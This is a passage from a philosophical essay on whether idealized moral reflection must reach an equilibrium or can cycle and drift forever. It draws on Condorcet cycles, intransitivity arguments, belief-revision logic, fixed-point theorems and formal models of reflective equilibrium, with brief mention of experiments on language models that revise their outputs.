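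This test requires the whole state to repeat exactly, not just the verdict. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), language models paraphrased sentences 15 times in a row. Each version closely resembled the one from two steps earlier, and the even-numbered versions formed one cluster and the odd-numbered versions another. This is good evidence of a two-step cycle, but it doesn't meet the test, because two similar states can still lead to different later states if the small difference between them affects the next step.

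The proof applies to groups too, if we treat the list of everyone's outlooks as a single state. Whether a group cycles or settles can depend on when its members revise their views. Suppose two friends disagree about whether a lie was wrong, and each finds the other's arguments completely convincing. If they always change their minds at the same time, they will keep swapping views and never agree. If one changes his mind first, they agree immediately.

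### Views that undermine themselves

Yudkowsky describes someone who would not want a banana tomorrow if she got one, but would complain indignantly that she wanted one if she didn't get it. He calls this kind of self-contradiction in a volition "muddle". It differs from spread because an AI could predict both of her reactions perfectly. Suppose the AI keeps revising its plan to match what she would want if it carried the plan out. If it plans to give her the banana, it predicts that she won't want it and decides to withhold it. If it plans to withhold the banana, it predicts her complaint and decides to give it to her. With 1 for giving and 0 for withholding, the revision step is *F*(*s*) = 1 − *s*, so each revision reverses the plan.

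Many wishes alternate without trouble. A man who wants coffee every morning and never at night has a settled preference about when to drink it. The banana case is harder because the conflicting wishes concern the same banana on the same day, and satisfying either wish produces the other.

Moral views can undermine themselves in a similar way. Suppose a man distrusts any moral view that he finds pleasant to hold. He thinks eating meat is fine, but notices how convenient this view is and gives it up. He then decides that eating meat is wrong, but notices how much he enjoys feeling virtuous and goes back to his first view. His rule has some merit, since people often believe what suits them, but holding either view gives him a reason to reject it. The Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", has much the same structure. So does the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a man's decision to go to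 either of two cities gives him a reason to prefer the other.

### Comparisons that go in a circle

A person can also go round in circles when none of her views undermines itself. Suppose a hospital doesn't have enough of a drug for everyone, and a doctor is considering four positions on who should get it:

- A: the sickest patients should come first.
- B: the patients who would gain the most years of life should come first.
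- C: the hospital should hold a lottery.
- D: the hospital should sell the drug to the highest bidders.

She thinks three considerations matter: need, benefit and fairness. On need, she ranks the positions ABCD, from best to worst. On benefit, she ranks them BCAD, because the sickest patients often die even with the drug, and under D some healthy rich people would buy doses just in case. On fairness, she ranks them CABD, because a lottery gives everyone the same chance, anyone might turn out to be the sickest, and B works against the old. Other people might rank the positions differently, but each of her three rankings is consistent.

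At each step of reflection, she compares her current position with the other three and moves to one that beats it on most considerations. If several do, she chooses the one with the largest margin, or, if the margins are equal, the one with the earlier letter. If none does, she keeps her current position.

| Current position | Positions that beat it | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, by 2 considerations to 1 | C |
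| B | A, by 2 to 1 | A |
| C | B, by 2 to 1 | B |
| D | A, B and C, each by 3 to 0 | A |

If she starts at D, her trajectory is therefore

D, A, C, B, A, C, B, A, …

without end. Reflection does achieve something here, because she gives up D after one step and never returns to it. "The hospital should not sell the drug" is an eventually stable judgment, although her position on how to distribute it keeps changing.

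Political theorists know this pattern as Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who found it in majority voting. Three voters can each have consistent preferences and still produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. In the doctor's case, three considerations in one person's mind take the place of the three voters.

Weighting the considerations unequally does not end her cycle as long as each has less than half the total weight. Suppose she gives need a weight of 40%, benefit 35% and fairness 25%. A then beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so the cycle remains. In general, A beats B unless benefit has at least half the weight, B beats C unless fairness does, and C beats A unless need does. She can therefore change her mind a good deal about how much fairness matters without ending the cycle.

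### A long series of pains

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that cycles also appear in value judgments that most people would be very reluctant to give up and that don't obviously involve counting. A critic might say the doctor's mistake was to treat considerations like voters, but that may not explain these cycles.

Their arguments use a spectrum of cases. Suppose someone has to suffer a year of agony or two years of pain that is only very slightly less intense. The year of agony seems better, since the pain is almost as bad in the second case and lasts twice as long. By the same reasoning, two years of this pain seem better than four years of pain that is slightly milder still. If the duration doubles at each step and the pain gets a little weaker, then after forty steps we arrive at a faint itch that lasts for about 1.1 trillion years. At every step, the shorter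 and slightly sharper pain seemed better. But many people also judge that a faint itch, however long it lasts, is better than a year of agony. Their judgments then form a circle with 41 members:

agony is better than *P*₁, which is better than *P*₂, …, which is better than the itch, which is better than agony.

Most philosophers assume that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then *x* is better than *z*. Given transitivity, the forty small comparisons imply that the agony is better than the itch. Rachels and Temkin use such cases to challenge transitivity. On Temkin's explanation, different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration determines which of two pains is better when they are nearly equal in intensity, but intensity does when one is agony and the other an itch. Someone who compares outcomes this way and always moves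 to one she judges better could go from the itch through shorter and sharper pains to the agony, and then back to the itch.

Defenders of transitivity reply that at least one of the 41 comparisons must be mistaken. The mistake might be in the comparison between the itch and the agony, because nobody can properly imagine a trillion years. Or one of the small steps might be wrong, even though none of them looks wrong. Similarly, removing a single grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap.

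The reply is stronger than it may appear, because a single mistake among so many comparisons would be hard to find. Suppose someone knew that exactly one of the 41 comparisons was mistaken, but not which one. She should then be about 97.6% confident in each comparison, even though she knows they aren't all true. Strong intuitions about each comparison are therefore weak evidence that all of them are correct.

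This should satisfy a moral realist who accepts transitivity, because he can say that one comparison is false even if nobody ever finds out which. An idealizing subjectivist can't say this so easily, because it is still an open question whether she would give up any of the comparisons after ideal reflection. Perhaps a vivid understanding of a trillion years would change her mind about the itch. But if she understood all the outcomes perfectly and still made all 41 comparisons, her theory would have no other standard by which one of them was wrong.

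### Going round on true information

False information can keep someone changing her mind forever, for example if she believes whoever spoke last and is told alternately that a claim is true and that it is false. The logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets showed in *Group belief dynamics under iterated revision* (2009) that true information can have the same effect. They ask whether a group's beliefs settle or oscillate forever when its members receive true but uncertain announcements. Their *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (2011) sets out the results for one person.

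They represent a person's beliefs as a ranking of possibilities from most to least plausible, and the person believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. Their example is Charles, a pollster, who thinks that a voter called Mary will probably vote Democrat. If she doesn't, he thinks it more likely that she won't vote at all than that she will vote Republican. In fact she will vote Republican. Charles now hears a sentence from an informant, and his response depends on how much he trusts the informant:

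- With complete trust, he deletes every possibility in which the sentence is false. Baltag and Smets call this an *update*.
- With strong trust, he moves every possibility in which the sentence is true above every possibility in which it is false, and otherwise leaves the order alone. This is a *radical upgrade*.
- With bare trust, he moves only the most plausible possibility in which the sentence is true to the top, and otherwise leaves the order alone. This is a *conservative upgrade*.

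If the sentence is only about how Mary will vote, hearing it a second time changes nothing. But a sentence about Charles's own beliefs can become true or false as he revises them. In *Learning by Questions and Answers*, Smets gives the example "You are wrong about this." Once Charles has accepted it and corrected his belief, it is no longer true, so nobody can truthfully tell him the same thing again. In this case, he changes his mind only once.

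Other sentences can stay true however often the informant repeats them. Suppose Charles barely trusts an informant who tells him, "Either Mary will vote Republican, or you are wrong about whether she will vote Democrat." Charles believes she will vote Democrat, so the sentence is true if she votes Republican or doesn't vote. He finds not voting the more plausible of the two, so he ranks it first and now believes she won't vote. The informant then repeats the sentence. Charles no longer thinks Mary will vote Democrat, so he would be wrong if she did, and the sentence is now true if she votes Democrat or Republican. He ranks voting Democrat first again and is back where he began.

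The right-hand column of the table shows what happens when Charles strongly trusts the informant and hears a more complicated sentence: "If you truthfully learned that Mary won't vote Republican, you would then be wrong about whether she will vote Democrat." Each cell lists the possibilities from most to least plausible.

| Times Charles has heard the sentence | Bare trust, first sentence | Strong trust, second sentence |
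|---|---|---|
| 0 | Democrat, no vote, Republican | Democrat, no vote, Republican |
| 1 | no vote, Democrat, Republican | no vote, Republican, Democrat |
| 2 | Democrat, no vote, Republican | Republican, Democrat, no vote |
| 3 | no vote, Democrat, Republican | Republican, no vote, Democrat |
| 4 | Democrat, no vote, Republican | Republican, Democrat, no vote |

Both columns end in a cycle of two rankings, although every announcement was true. With bare trust, Charles's actual belief alternates between two falsehoods, and he never comes to believe that Mary will vote Republican. With strong trust, he believes this from the second announcement onwards, and he keeps revising only what he would believe if he learned that she will not.

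Baltag and Smets prove that the difference holds generally when there are finitely many possibilities. Updates always lead to a fixed point, since Charles can only delete possibilities and will eventually have none left to delete. With radical upgrades on true sentences, the full ranking may cycle forever, but plain beliefs always stabilize. If he hears the same true sentence each time, and it refers only to facts, knowledge and plain beliefs, the full ranking stabilizes too. With conservative upgrades, even plain beliefs may never stabilize.

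Plain beliefs stabilize under radical upgrades because the set of possibilities that Charles finds at least as plausible as the real one can only shrink. Each announced sentence is true in the real case, so a radical upgrade moves every possibility in which the sentence is false below the real case, and possibilities already below it stay there. Because the set is finite, it eventually stops shrinking. From then on, every announced sentence must be true throughout the set, so the order within it stays the same. The set includes whatever Charles finds most plausible, so his plain beliefs stay the same too. A conservative upgrade lifts only one possibility, or several if they tie, and the real case may not be among them.

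If the true announcements are informative enough to distinguish the real case from all the others, radical upgrades will eventually give Charles all and only true beliefs, as far as his language can express them. But he may never know that his beliefs have stabilized, because he may still think the next announcement could change his mind. Baltag and Smets conclude that keeping as many old beliefs as possible is in tension with getting closer to the truth, though we expect both of a rational person. Conservative upgrades, which change as little as possible each time, are the ones that allow Charles to go back and forth between falsehoods.

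A moral realist can take some comfort from this. If there are finitely many possible moral truths, and a person strongly trusts a series of true claims about them, her plain moral beliefs will eventually stop changing. But she would have to hear only true claims, and arguments in ethics don't guarantee that. The difficulty is more serious for an idealizing subjectivist, because the proof depends on the real case always staying in the upper group, and her theory has no independent moral fact to serve as the real case.

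### Noticing the cycle

One might object that an ideal reflector would notice the cycle and try to end it. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She starts with a ticket to New York and pays $50 each time she can swap her ticket for one she prefers. After three swaps she has a ticket to New York again and is $150 poorer. Once she understood this, she would presumably change her preferences, perhaps by ranking New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third.

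Experiments with language models give some evidence on whether a system that revises its own work will stop by itself. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, had six models rewrite their own standing instructions, usually for up to 20 rounds, and let them stop when they saw nothing left to improve. The models chose to stop in 31 of 54 runs, including all 18 runs with two Claude models but only one of nine with GPT-4o. In one run GPT-4o made 101 revisions without stopping, many of which just replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". The models were revising instructions rather than moral verdicts, and one that chose to stop might still have made changes if it had continued. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models judged 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas and could revise their verdicts in response to each other for up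 to four rounds. Depending on the pair, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas, in a later round on 25% to 39%, and never on about 9% to 17%. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly told models to correct their answers, for example by removing bias or offensive language, and found that average scores levelled off within five or ten rounds. But an average can stay level while individual answers alternate, so we can't infer from these results how often a model's moral verdicts would cycle.

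Even a reflector who is certain to notice the cycle has to decide where to break it. The traveller can restore consistency by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each choice puts a different city first. The money she has lost gives her a reason to reverse one of them, but no reason to choose any particular one. If she preferred Los Angeles to New York only because she had misread the price of a hotel, she should reverse that preference. Many actual cycles probably involve such a mistake or a weak preference, and the objection succeeds against them. It is weaker when all three preferences are equally strong and well informed. The financial pressure also disappears when a person is only reflecting, because an ideal reflector loses nothing by going round again.

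Memory can sometimes supply the missing reason. When Charles first hears his barely trusted informant, the sentence is false if Mary votes Democrat. When he hears it again, it is false if she doesn't vote. If he remembered both announcements and what he believed each time, and trusted them enough to combine them, he could work out that she will vote Republican. He keeps cycling because his way of revising discards this information.

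The doctor has no similar information to recover. If she remembers every step, her full state never repeats, and the finite-state proof no longer applies. But unless the memory affects what she does next, she will still go from A to C to B and back to A.

She could adopt a rule that uses her memory, such as stopping at the first position she recognises. She then stops at A if she starts at D, and at B if she starts at B. If she starts at D but breaks ties in favour of the later letter, she moves first to C and eventually stops there. The right way to distribute a drug seems unlikely to depend on how the positions are lettered. She could instead refuse to return to any position she has left. From D she would then go through A and C to B and stay there. Both rules seem sensible, but they give different answers from the same start. Whichever position she stops at, she knows that another beats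 it on two of her three considerations.

A better response might be to conclude that A, B and C are equally good. If she adds up each position's places in her three rankings, A, B and C each get 6 and D gets 12, where lower is better. She could then keep whichever of the three she held, since she would have no reason to prefer another. This would be a genuine equilibrium, but noticing the cycle wouldn't be enough to get her there. She would have to stop believing that C is better than A, B is better than C and A is better than B, even though giving up just one of these beliefs would also break the cycle. To do that, she would need to care more about treating the three positions alike than about any of the comparisons. If Rachels and Temkin had persuaded her that "better than" can go in a circle, she might not think her beliefs need to change.

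She could also reflect on whether it is best to break the cycle by stopping at a familiar position, refusing to go back, or declaring a tie. But she might again rank these options differently depending on which consideration she used, and her comparisons could form a cycle too.

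## Conditions under which reflection must settle

Some ways of revising views can't produce endless cycles or drift. Mathematicians have proved this for several kinds of step, but each proof relies on a condition that, applied to moral reflection, is a substantial claim about how people change their minds.

### Disagreements that always shrink

Suppose a woman is considering what percentage of her income she should give to charity, and each round of reflection takes her from *x* to

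*F*(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 3.

If she starts at 0, she moves to 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, approaching 6, which is an equilibrium because *F*(6) = 6. If she starts at 20, she moves to 13, 9.5, 7.75 and 6.875, approaching 6 from above. Each step halves her distance from 6 and the distance between the positions reached from any two starting points.

The Polish mathematician Stefan Banach proved a general theorem about such steps in the 1920s. Let *d*(*s*, *t*) be the distance between two states. A step is a contraction if there is a fixed number *k* below 1 such that, for all states *s* and *t*,

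*d*(*F*(*s*), *F*(*t*)) ≤ *k* · *d*(*s*, *t*).

In the charity example, *k* is 0.5. By Banach's theorem, a contraction has exactly one equilibrium and every trajectory approaches it, provided the space of states has no gaps where a limit should be.

To see why, let *c* be the size of a person's first change. Her second change is at most *kc*, her third at most *k*²*c*, and so on, so her changes add up to at most *c*/(1 − *k*). Because this total is finite, her trajectory must approach some state *L*. As her stages approach *L*, the states that follow them approach *F*(*L*). But those states are later stages of the same trajectory, so they also approach *L*, and therefore *F*(*L*) = *L*. There can't be a second equilibrium, because a step would leave the distance between the two equilibria unchanged, and every step must shrink the distance between two different states.

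A contraction doesn't guarantee that revision stops. The woman who starts at 0 never quite reaches 6, though she would keep that view if she held it. The person who kept halving her extra concern for compatriots was approaching complete impartiality, which she couldn't bear. Her revision step took two almost identical amounts of extra concern, zero and a tiny positive number, to amounts far apart, which a contraction can't do.

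An observer can also use the theorem to limit how much further a person might move. If her last change had size *c*, she can move at most *kc*/(1 − *k*) further. At 5.25 the woman has just moved by 0.75, so she can't be more than 0.75 from her destination. But the theorem requires a fixed *k*, and it isn't enough that every step brings people closer together. On the positions from 1 upwards, the step *F*(*x*) = *x* + 1/*x* reduces the distance between any two positions, but by less and less as they rise, and it has no equilibrium. Someone who starts at 1 moves to 2, 2.5 and 2.9, and passes 100 after about 5,000 steps.

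Applied to ethics, the condition requires each round of reflection to bring any two people's moral views closer by at least a fixed proportion. A pacifist and a fascist who kept reflecting would therefore approach the same outlook. Anyone who doubts that reflection leads people to agree will reject the condition. It can also fail for people who already nearly agree. Suppose one person is 49% confident in a principle and another is 51% confident, and each adopts it only if she is more than half convinced. Only the second will adopt it, so reflection turns a tiny difference into a complete disagreement.

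We can realistically hope for contraction only where moral views come in degrees. If outlooks are instead lists of yes-or-no answers, and the distance between two outlooks is the number of answers on which they differ, then contraction would require two outlooks that differ on one answer to become identical after one step of reflection. Since we can turn any outlook into any other by changing one answer at a time, every outlook would have to lead to the same one in a single step.

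### Judgments that are only ever added

A person must also settle if she has finitely many judgments to consider and never withdraws one she has accepted. If there are a hundred, she can add each only once, so she can make at most a hundred changes.

Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved a related theorem that also covers infinite pools. Treat a state as the set of judgments a person accepts. A step *F* is monotone if, whenever a set *S* is part of a larger set *T*, *F*(*S*) is part of *F*(*T*). This means that starting a round of reflection with extra judgments never removes a judgment from the result. Every monotone step has an equilibrium. To find one, let *U* be the union of all sets *S* that the step preserves, meaning that *F*(*S*) contains everything in *S*. Each such *S* is part of *U*, so *F*(*S*) is part of *F*(*U*). *F*(*U*) therefore contains every such *S*, and so contains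 all of *U*. Because *F* is monotone, *F*(*F*(*U*)) then contains *F*(*U*), so *F*(*U*) is itself one of the preserved sets and is part of *U*. Since each contains the other, *F*(*U*) = *U*.

Someone who starts with no judgments and revises monotonically will only add judgments. But if she starts with some judgments already, she may cycle. Suppose there are two judgments, and each revision replaces either one with the other. Accepting neither and accepting both are equilibria, but a person who accepts just one will swap it for the other forever.

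Monotone revision describes someone working out what her fixed principles imply fairly well, but it describes reflective equilibrium poorly, because reflective equilibrium allows a person to give up anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls treats even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, as only "provisional fixed points". Suppose someone starts out accepting both that one must always save the largest number and that one must not push a man off a bridge to save five. If she never withdraws a judgment, she will settle on a contradiction. We could require every outlook to be consistent, but then the union in the proof may not be a permissible outlook, and the theorem no longer applies.

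Baumgaertner and Lassiter do not let the agents in their model reverse a verdict. They describe a case as a string of yes-or-no features. In a moral example, these might include whether an action uses force and whether the victim consented. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features on which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. She goes through the cases one by one, accepting those that fall under her rule and rejecting the rest. Some cases come with an intuition, and when it clashes with her rule, she can ignore it, choose a new central case, change her tolerance or postpone the decision. But she may not change her rule in a way that would reverse an earlier verdict, and when she returns to a postponed case, she no longer has the intuition. She therefore considers each case at most twice. Baumgaertner and Lassiter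 adopt these restrictions so that every agent reaches an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that agents might otherwise reclassify the same cases forever.

When ten agents reflected separately from different starting rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents who started with the same rule still diverged, and they diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions, because every clash gave them another choice to make. They agreed well only if they also had the same habits for resolving clashes, the same ranking of features, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases. Agents who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than those who usually changed the central case, but some of the first group became so strict that they accepted no cases. Clustering intuitions around one key feature improved agreement only when there were few intuitions.

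A contraction would make everyone approach the same equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter find that individuals may keep revising forever unless the method forces them to settle, but the choices that let each person settle can lead them to different equilibria. Their agents never talk to each other, and the researchers suspect that agents who shared their rules and verdicts would agree much sooner.

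### A score that every change raises

If there are finitely many states and every change raises some fixed score, reflection must stop. A person can't return to a state she has left, because that would lower her score. With *N* states, she can make at most *N* − 1 changes. The changes of the doctor who moved from A to C to B and back to A don't meet this condition, since no fixed score can rise at all three steps.

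When there are infinitely many states, rising scores don't guarantee that reflection settles. Someone might drift through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, … with scores of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, improving forever without reaching a score of 1.

If there are finitely many states and no cycles, a fixed step leads to an equilibrium from every starting point. We can then score each state as minus the number of changes still to come, and every change raises the score by one. Since such a score exists whenever there are no cycles, its existence doesn't explain why there are none. An explanation requires a score we can describe without already knowing where reflection leads, such as how well a person's principles fit her judgments.

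The standard for scoring outlooks must also stay the same. Suppose someone adopts a simple theory because she values simplicity, but living with its implications teaches her to care more about particular cases. She may then return to her old view, and each move will have been an improvement by the standard she held at the time. So the moral claim is that a single standard makes some outlooks better than others, that every revision is an improvement by that standard, and that reflection never changes it. A moral realist might accept this if he thinks reflection brings people steadily closer to the truth. An idealizing subjectivist has to find the standard among the person's own values, and it is hard to see why ideal reflection should leave that one value unchanged.

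### The score at work

The computer model of Beisbart and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to describe reflective equilibrium as a search for a higher score. The three parts of its score are easy to calculate. For a topic with *N* sentences, not counting their negations:

- Account is 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *D* measures the mismatch between theory and commitments. A commitment adds 1 to *D* if the theory contradicts it or doesn't imply it. A sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on adds 0.3.
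- Systematicity is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*q*)², where *p* is the number of principles in the theory and *q* is the number of sentences it implies, including the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness is 1 − (*L*/*N*)², where *L* is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or now denies. New commitments cost nothing.

In one of their examples, the topic has seven sentences. Let us call two of them P and Q, for rival principles, and the other five *a* to *e*, for judgments about cases. P implies *a*, *b* and *c* but contradicts *d*. Q implies *c*, *d* and *e* but contradicts *b*. The person starts by accepting all five judgments and has no view on P or Q. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Applying the formulas to each step gives these scores:

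| Step | Theory | Commitments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | Q, *a* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | 0.970 |
| 2. Revise the commitments | Q, *a* | Q, *a*, *c*, *d*, *e*, not *b*, not P | 0.987 |
| 3. Revise the theory | Q | Q, *a*, *c*, *d*, *e*, not *b*, not P | 0.991 |
| 4. Revise the commitments | Q | Q, *c*, *d*, *e*, not *b*, not P | 0.992 |
| 5 and 6. Revise both again | no change | no change | 0.992 |

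She gives up *b* because Q contradicts it, and rejects P because P implies *b*. Nothing in Q conflicts with *a*, but the theory needs an extra principle to cover *a*, and at step 3 dropping that principle improves systematicity more than it reduces account. Once the theory no longer implies *a*, keeping *a* as a commitment reduces account more than dropping it reduces faithfulness, so she gives it up too.

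At step 1, the theory consisting of P and *e* scores as well as the one consisting of Q and *a*, and the model chooses between them at random. If it had chosen the other, she would have ended up accepting P, denying *d* and having no view on *e*. Both outcomes have the highest possible score, so the principle she finally accepts depends on that random choice.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. The options at a theory step include the current theory, and those at a commitment step include the current commitments, so choosing the best option can't lower the score. If the current option ties for best, the person keeps it. Without this rule, she might switch back and forth forever between two equally good states. With it, every change raises the score, and the changes must end because a finite pool of sentences allows only finitely many states. Termination is therefore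 a theorem in this model, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter stipulate rules to secure it. But the theorem follows easily once we describe reflection as the pursuit of a higher score by a fixed standard, and someone who doubts that reflection settles will doubt that description.

In simulations with the same logical structure, Beisbart and colleagues found that 95% of the equilibria reached from 500 random starting points had the highest possible score. With 500 random choices of weights, the figure was 88%. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants across a much wider range of topics and weights. Their results are less encouraging, though they warn that the results depend heavily on the weights and the number of sentences. Their chapter *Full RE States* reports that only about 9% of runs of the original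 model ended in a state that had both the highest possible score and a theory implying all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Another chapter, *Consistency*, reports that about 73% of the original model's equilibria had consistent commitments. In the rest, the person had stopped revising even though her commitments implied a contradiction.

These failures are compatible with the proof, because an equilibrium in the model is a state that the person can't improve by changing only her theory or only her commitments. She might still do better by changing both at once. Even the state with the best possible score may not be fully consistent, since the score also counts simplicity and closeness to her first views.

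### Equilibria that reflection can miss

A person may miss an equilibrium just because she moves too far at each step. Suppose the woman thinking about charity overreacts. When she gives little, the needs of strangers move her to give a lot, and when she gives a lot, the burden on her family moves her to give little. Her step is

*F*(*x*) = 10 − *x*,

and 5 is an equilibrium because 10 − 5 = 5. But if she starts at 2, she moves to 8, then back to 2, and so on forever.

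Suppose her sister has the same thoughts at every point but moves only halfway towards the figure they suggest. At 2, her thoughts suggest 8, so she moves to 5. At 5, they suggest 5, so she stays there.

More generally, a person who moves a fraction *m* of the way from *x* to *F*(*x*) ends up at *x* + *m*(*F*(*x*) − *x*). For this *F*, each step multiplies her distance from 5 by |1 − 2*m*|, and she crosses to the other side of 5 if *m* is more than 1/2.

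| Fraction *m* | Trajectory from 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2, 3.5, 4.25, 4.625, … | approaches 5 |
| 0.5 | 2, 5, 5, 5, … | settles on 5 |
| 0.9 | 2, 7.4, 3.08, 6.536, … | approaches 5 from alternating sides |
| 1 | 2, 8, 2, 8, … | cycles |
| 1.1 | 2, 8.6, 0.68, 10.184, … | swings further each time |

All five people have the same equilibrium, because each moves a fraction of the way from *x* to *F*(*x*) and so stays at *x* only when *F*(*x*) = *x*. They also agree about what the considerations favour at every point, so whether they settle depends only on how far they move in one step.

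This is awkward for an idealizing subjectivist. If she says that 5% is the right amount for the sister but that no amount is right for the woman who cycles, she makes their obligations depend on how quickly they change their minds. The subjectivist could instead say that 5% is right for both, since it is the only figure either would keep. But then a view can have authority even though reflection doesn't lead to it. The woman who cycles would stay close to 5% only if she started close to it, and from 5.1% she would move to 4.9% and back forever.

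Telling people to move only halfway toward each new view doesn't cure every cycle. A stronger overreaction, such as *F*(*x*) = 25 − 4*x*, also has its equilibrium at 5, but halfway steps from 4 lead to 6.5, 2.75 and 8.375, which is further from 5 each time. Moving a fifth of the way would take this person to 5 in one step. Sometimes there is no halfway position. A person can give 5% instead of 2% or 8%, but a surgeon can't half-perform a transplant, and someone who thinks only in terms of right and wrong has no intermediate verdict to adopt.

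Theorems that prove only that an equilibrium exists leave open whether people can find it. On a scale from 0 to 10, every continuous revision step has an equilibrium. At 0 a person can't move down and at 10 she can't move up, so somewhere in the range the suggested move must be zero. Shizuo Kakutani proved a more general theorem that covers steps with several possible next states. *Is Justice a Fixed Point?* draws on his theorem to argue that some societies may plausibly have no equilibrium state of justice, and that political theorists should study processes of change as well as stable end states. A theorist who already has a particular state in mind doesn't need an existence theorem, because she can apply a revision step to that state and see whether anything changes.

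Step size also matters in the formal model, where everyone settles. In the original version, a person can replace all her commitments at once, but in two of the variants that Freivogel and Cacean tested, she can change her attitude to only one sentence at a time. *General Ensemble Properties* reports that people who can take large steps often revise their commitments just once, while those who take small steps need more rounds, and increasingly so as the number of sentences grows. Small steps are also less likely to end in a state with the highest possible score. According to *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, 75% of runs of the original model reached such a state, compared with 35% of runs of its small-step version. In the other pair of variants, which penalise mismatches in proportion to their number, the figures were 73% and 54%.

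Moving halfway keeps the overreacting woman out of a cycle, but small steps can leave a person in this model with a mediocre outlook that no small change would improve. Even with large steps, a person can't reach many of the best outlooks. On average, the original model could reach only 49% of the highest-scoring states from its given starting point, and the share was as low as 14% for one small-step variant.

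### Preferring what one already has

A tendency to favour whatever one has now also prevents cycles. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, asks whether economists can still say that someone has become better off if her preferences have changed. He considers improvement sequences, in which a person moves through a series of situations, preferring each new one to the last at the time she moves. If such a sequence can lead back to where it started, "better off" loses its meaning.

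He proves that this can't happen if her preferences are adaptive, meaning roughly that she values a situation more once she is used to it. There is then also a fixed score, which he calls a quasi-utility function, and one situation scores higher than another if she can reach it from the other through a series of improvements. Rising scores again rule out cycles, but here he derives the score from a fact about psychology. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) he adds that improvement sequences are free of cycles *only* if preferences are adaptive, and argues that institutions need such preferences to be stable and legitimate.

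The simplest case is a cycle between two states. Suppose a woman who eats meat comes to prefer being a vegetarian. If she still prefers it once she has become one, she won't go straight back. But someone who always prefers the diet she isn't following may switch forever.

Longer circles are harder to rule out. Suppose a man is choosing between three ways of life, X, Y and Z:

| Way of life he has now | His ranking, from best to worst |
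|---|---|
| X | Y, X, Z |
| Y | Z, Y, X |
| Z | X, Z, Y |

Each of his rankings is consistent, and he never regrets a move. After leaving X for Y, he still prefers Y to X, and the same is true of his moves from Y to Z and from Z to X. Yet he ends up back at X. Von Weizsäcker's proof excludes such cases by also assuming continuity, non-satiation and regularity. Continuity means, roughly, that small changes in what a person has don't make her preferences jump, and non-satiation means that she always wants more of something. These are common assumptions about people who buy food and housing. They are much less natural for someone choosing between a few moral positions, who can't have slightly more of utilitarianism and doesn't always want more of it.

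A strong enough bias would stop the man anyway. If he moved only to a way of life he thought *much* better than his present one, and thought none of the others was, he would stay with whichever of X, Y and Z he started with. Enough inertia will stop any cycle, since in the extreme case nobody ever changes her mind and every outlook is an equilibrium.

Inertia is often sensible for real people. Changing our minds takes effort, other people rely on our commitments, and a new view may look attractive only because we haven't found its faults yet. An ideal reflector doesn't have these reasons, because she has unlimited time, nobody relies on the views she holds along the way, and she already knows the faults of every option she is considering.

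Jacob Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. In his view, subjective theories of rational preference can't plausibly condemn the bias, and on one objective theory it is rational to favour valuable things that already exist. For example, someone could rationally refuse to replace an old cathedral with a slightly more beautiful new one.

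The argument from existing value doesn't carry over easily to moral opinions. The old cathedral may deserve protection because it has its own history and the new one can't replace it. But a person's belief that lotteries are unfair doesn't become more credible because she already holds it. If she has found a view she considers slightly better supported, it would be strange to keep the old one for its own sake.

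Nebel's point about subjective theories is harder for an idealizing subjectivist to dismiss. If a person favours her present outlook and would still favour it after learning everything relevant, that bias is part of what she values, and the subjectivist has no independent ground for removing it. But this doesn't justify adding a bias she lacks. If ideal reflection would have led her from X to Y, and she stays with X only because the procedure was designed to favour her current view, then X isn't the outcome of her own reflection.

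Inertia can also make the outcome of reflection depend on the order in which someone considers her options. Suppose she scores outlooks and changes her mind only for a gain of more than two points. If she considers ten outlooks in turn, the first one point better than her own and each later one a point better than the last, and compares only neighbouring ones, she rejects the first and keeps her current outlook. If she hears about the tenth first, she adopts it at once. A real person might need such a threshold to avoid endless small adjustments, but an ideal reflector could compare all ten.

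Faithfulness, in the formal model, is a different kind of inertia because it ties people to their initial commitments rather than their current view. Freivogel and Cacean's appendix *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* shows how sharply its influence can change. In the variants that penalise mismatches in proportion to their number, if faithfulness has more weight than account, every state with the highest possible score keeps all of the person's initial commitments. If account has more weight, every such state has a theory that implies exactly the commitments she holds in that state. With weights of 0.40 for systematicity, 0.31 for faithfulness and 0.29 for account, her highest-scoring states therefore keep every initial commitment. If the weights for faithfulness and account are swapped, they may drop many. It would be hard to argue that an ideal reflector must have one set of weights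 rather than the other.

The proof by Beisbart and colleagues requires inertia only in its rule about ties. This seems harmless, since a person who keeps her current outlook when another is equally good loses nothing by her own standards.

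## Using the limit: judgments that are eventually never given up

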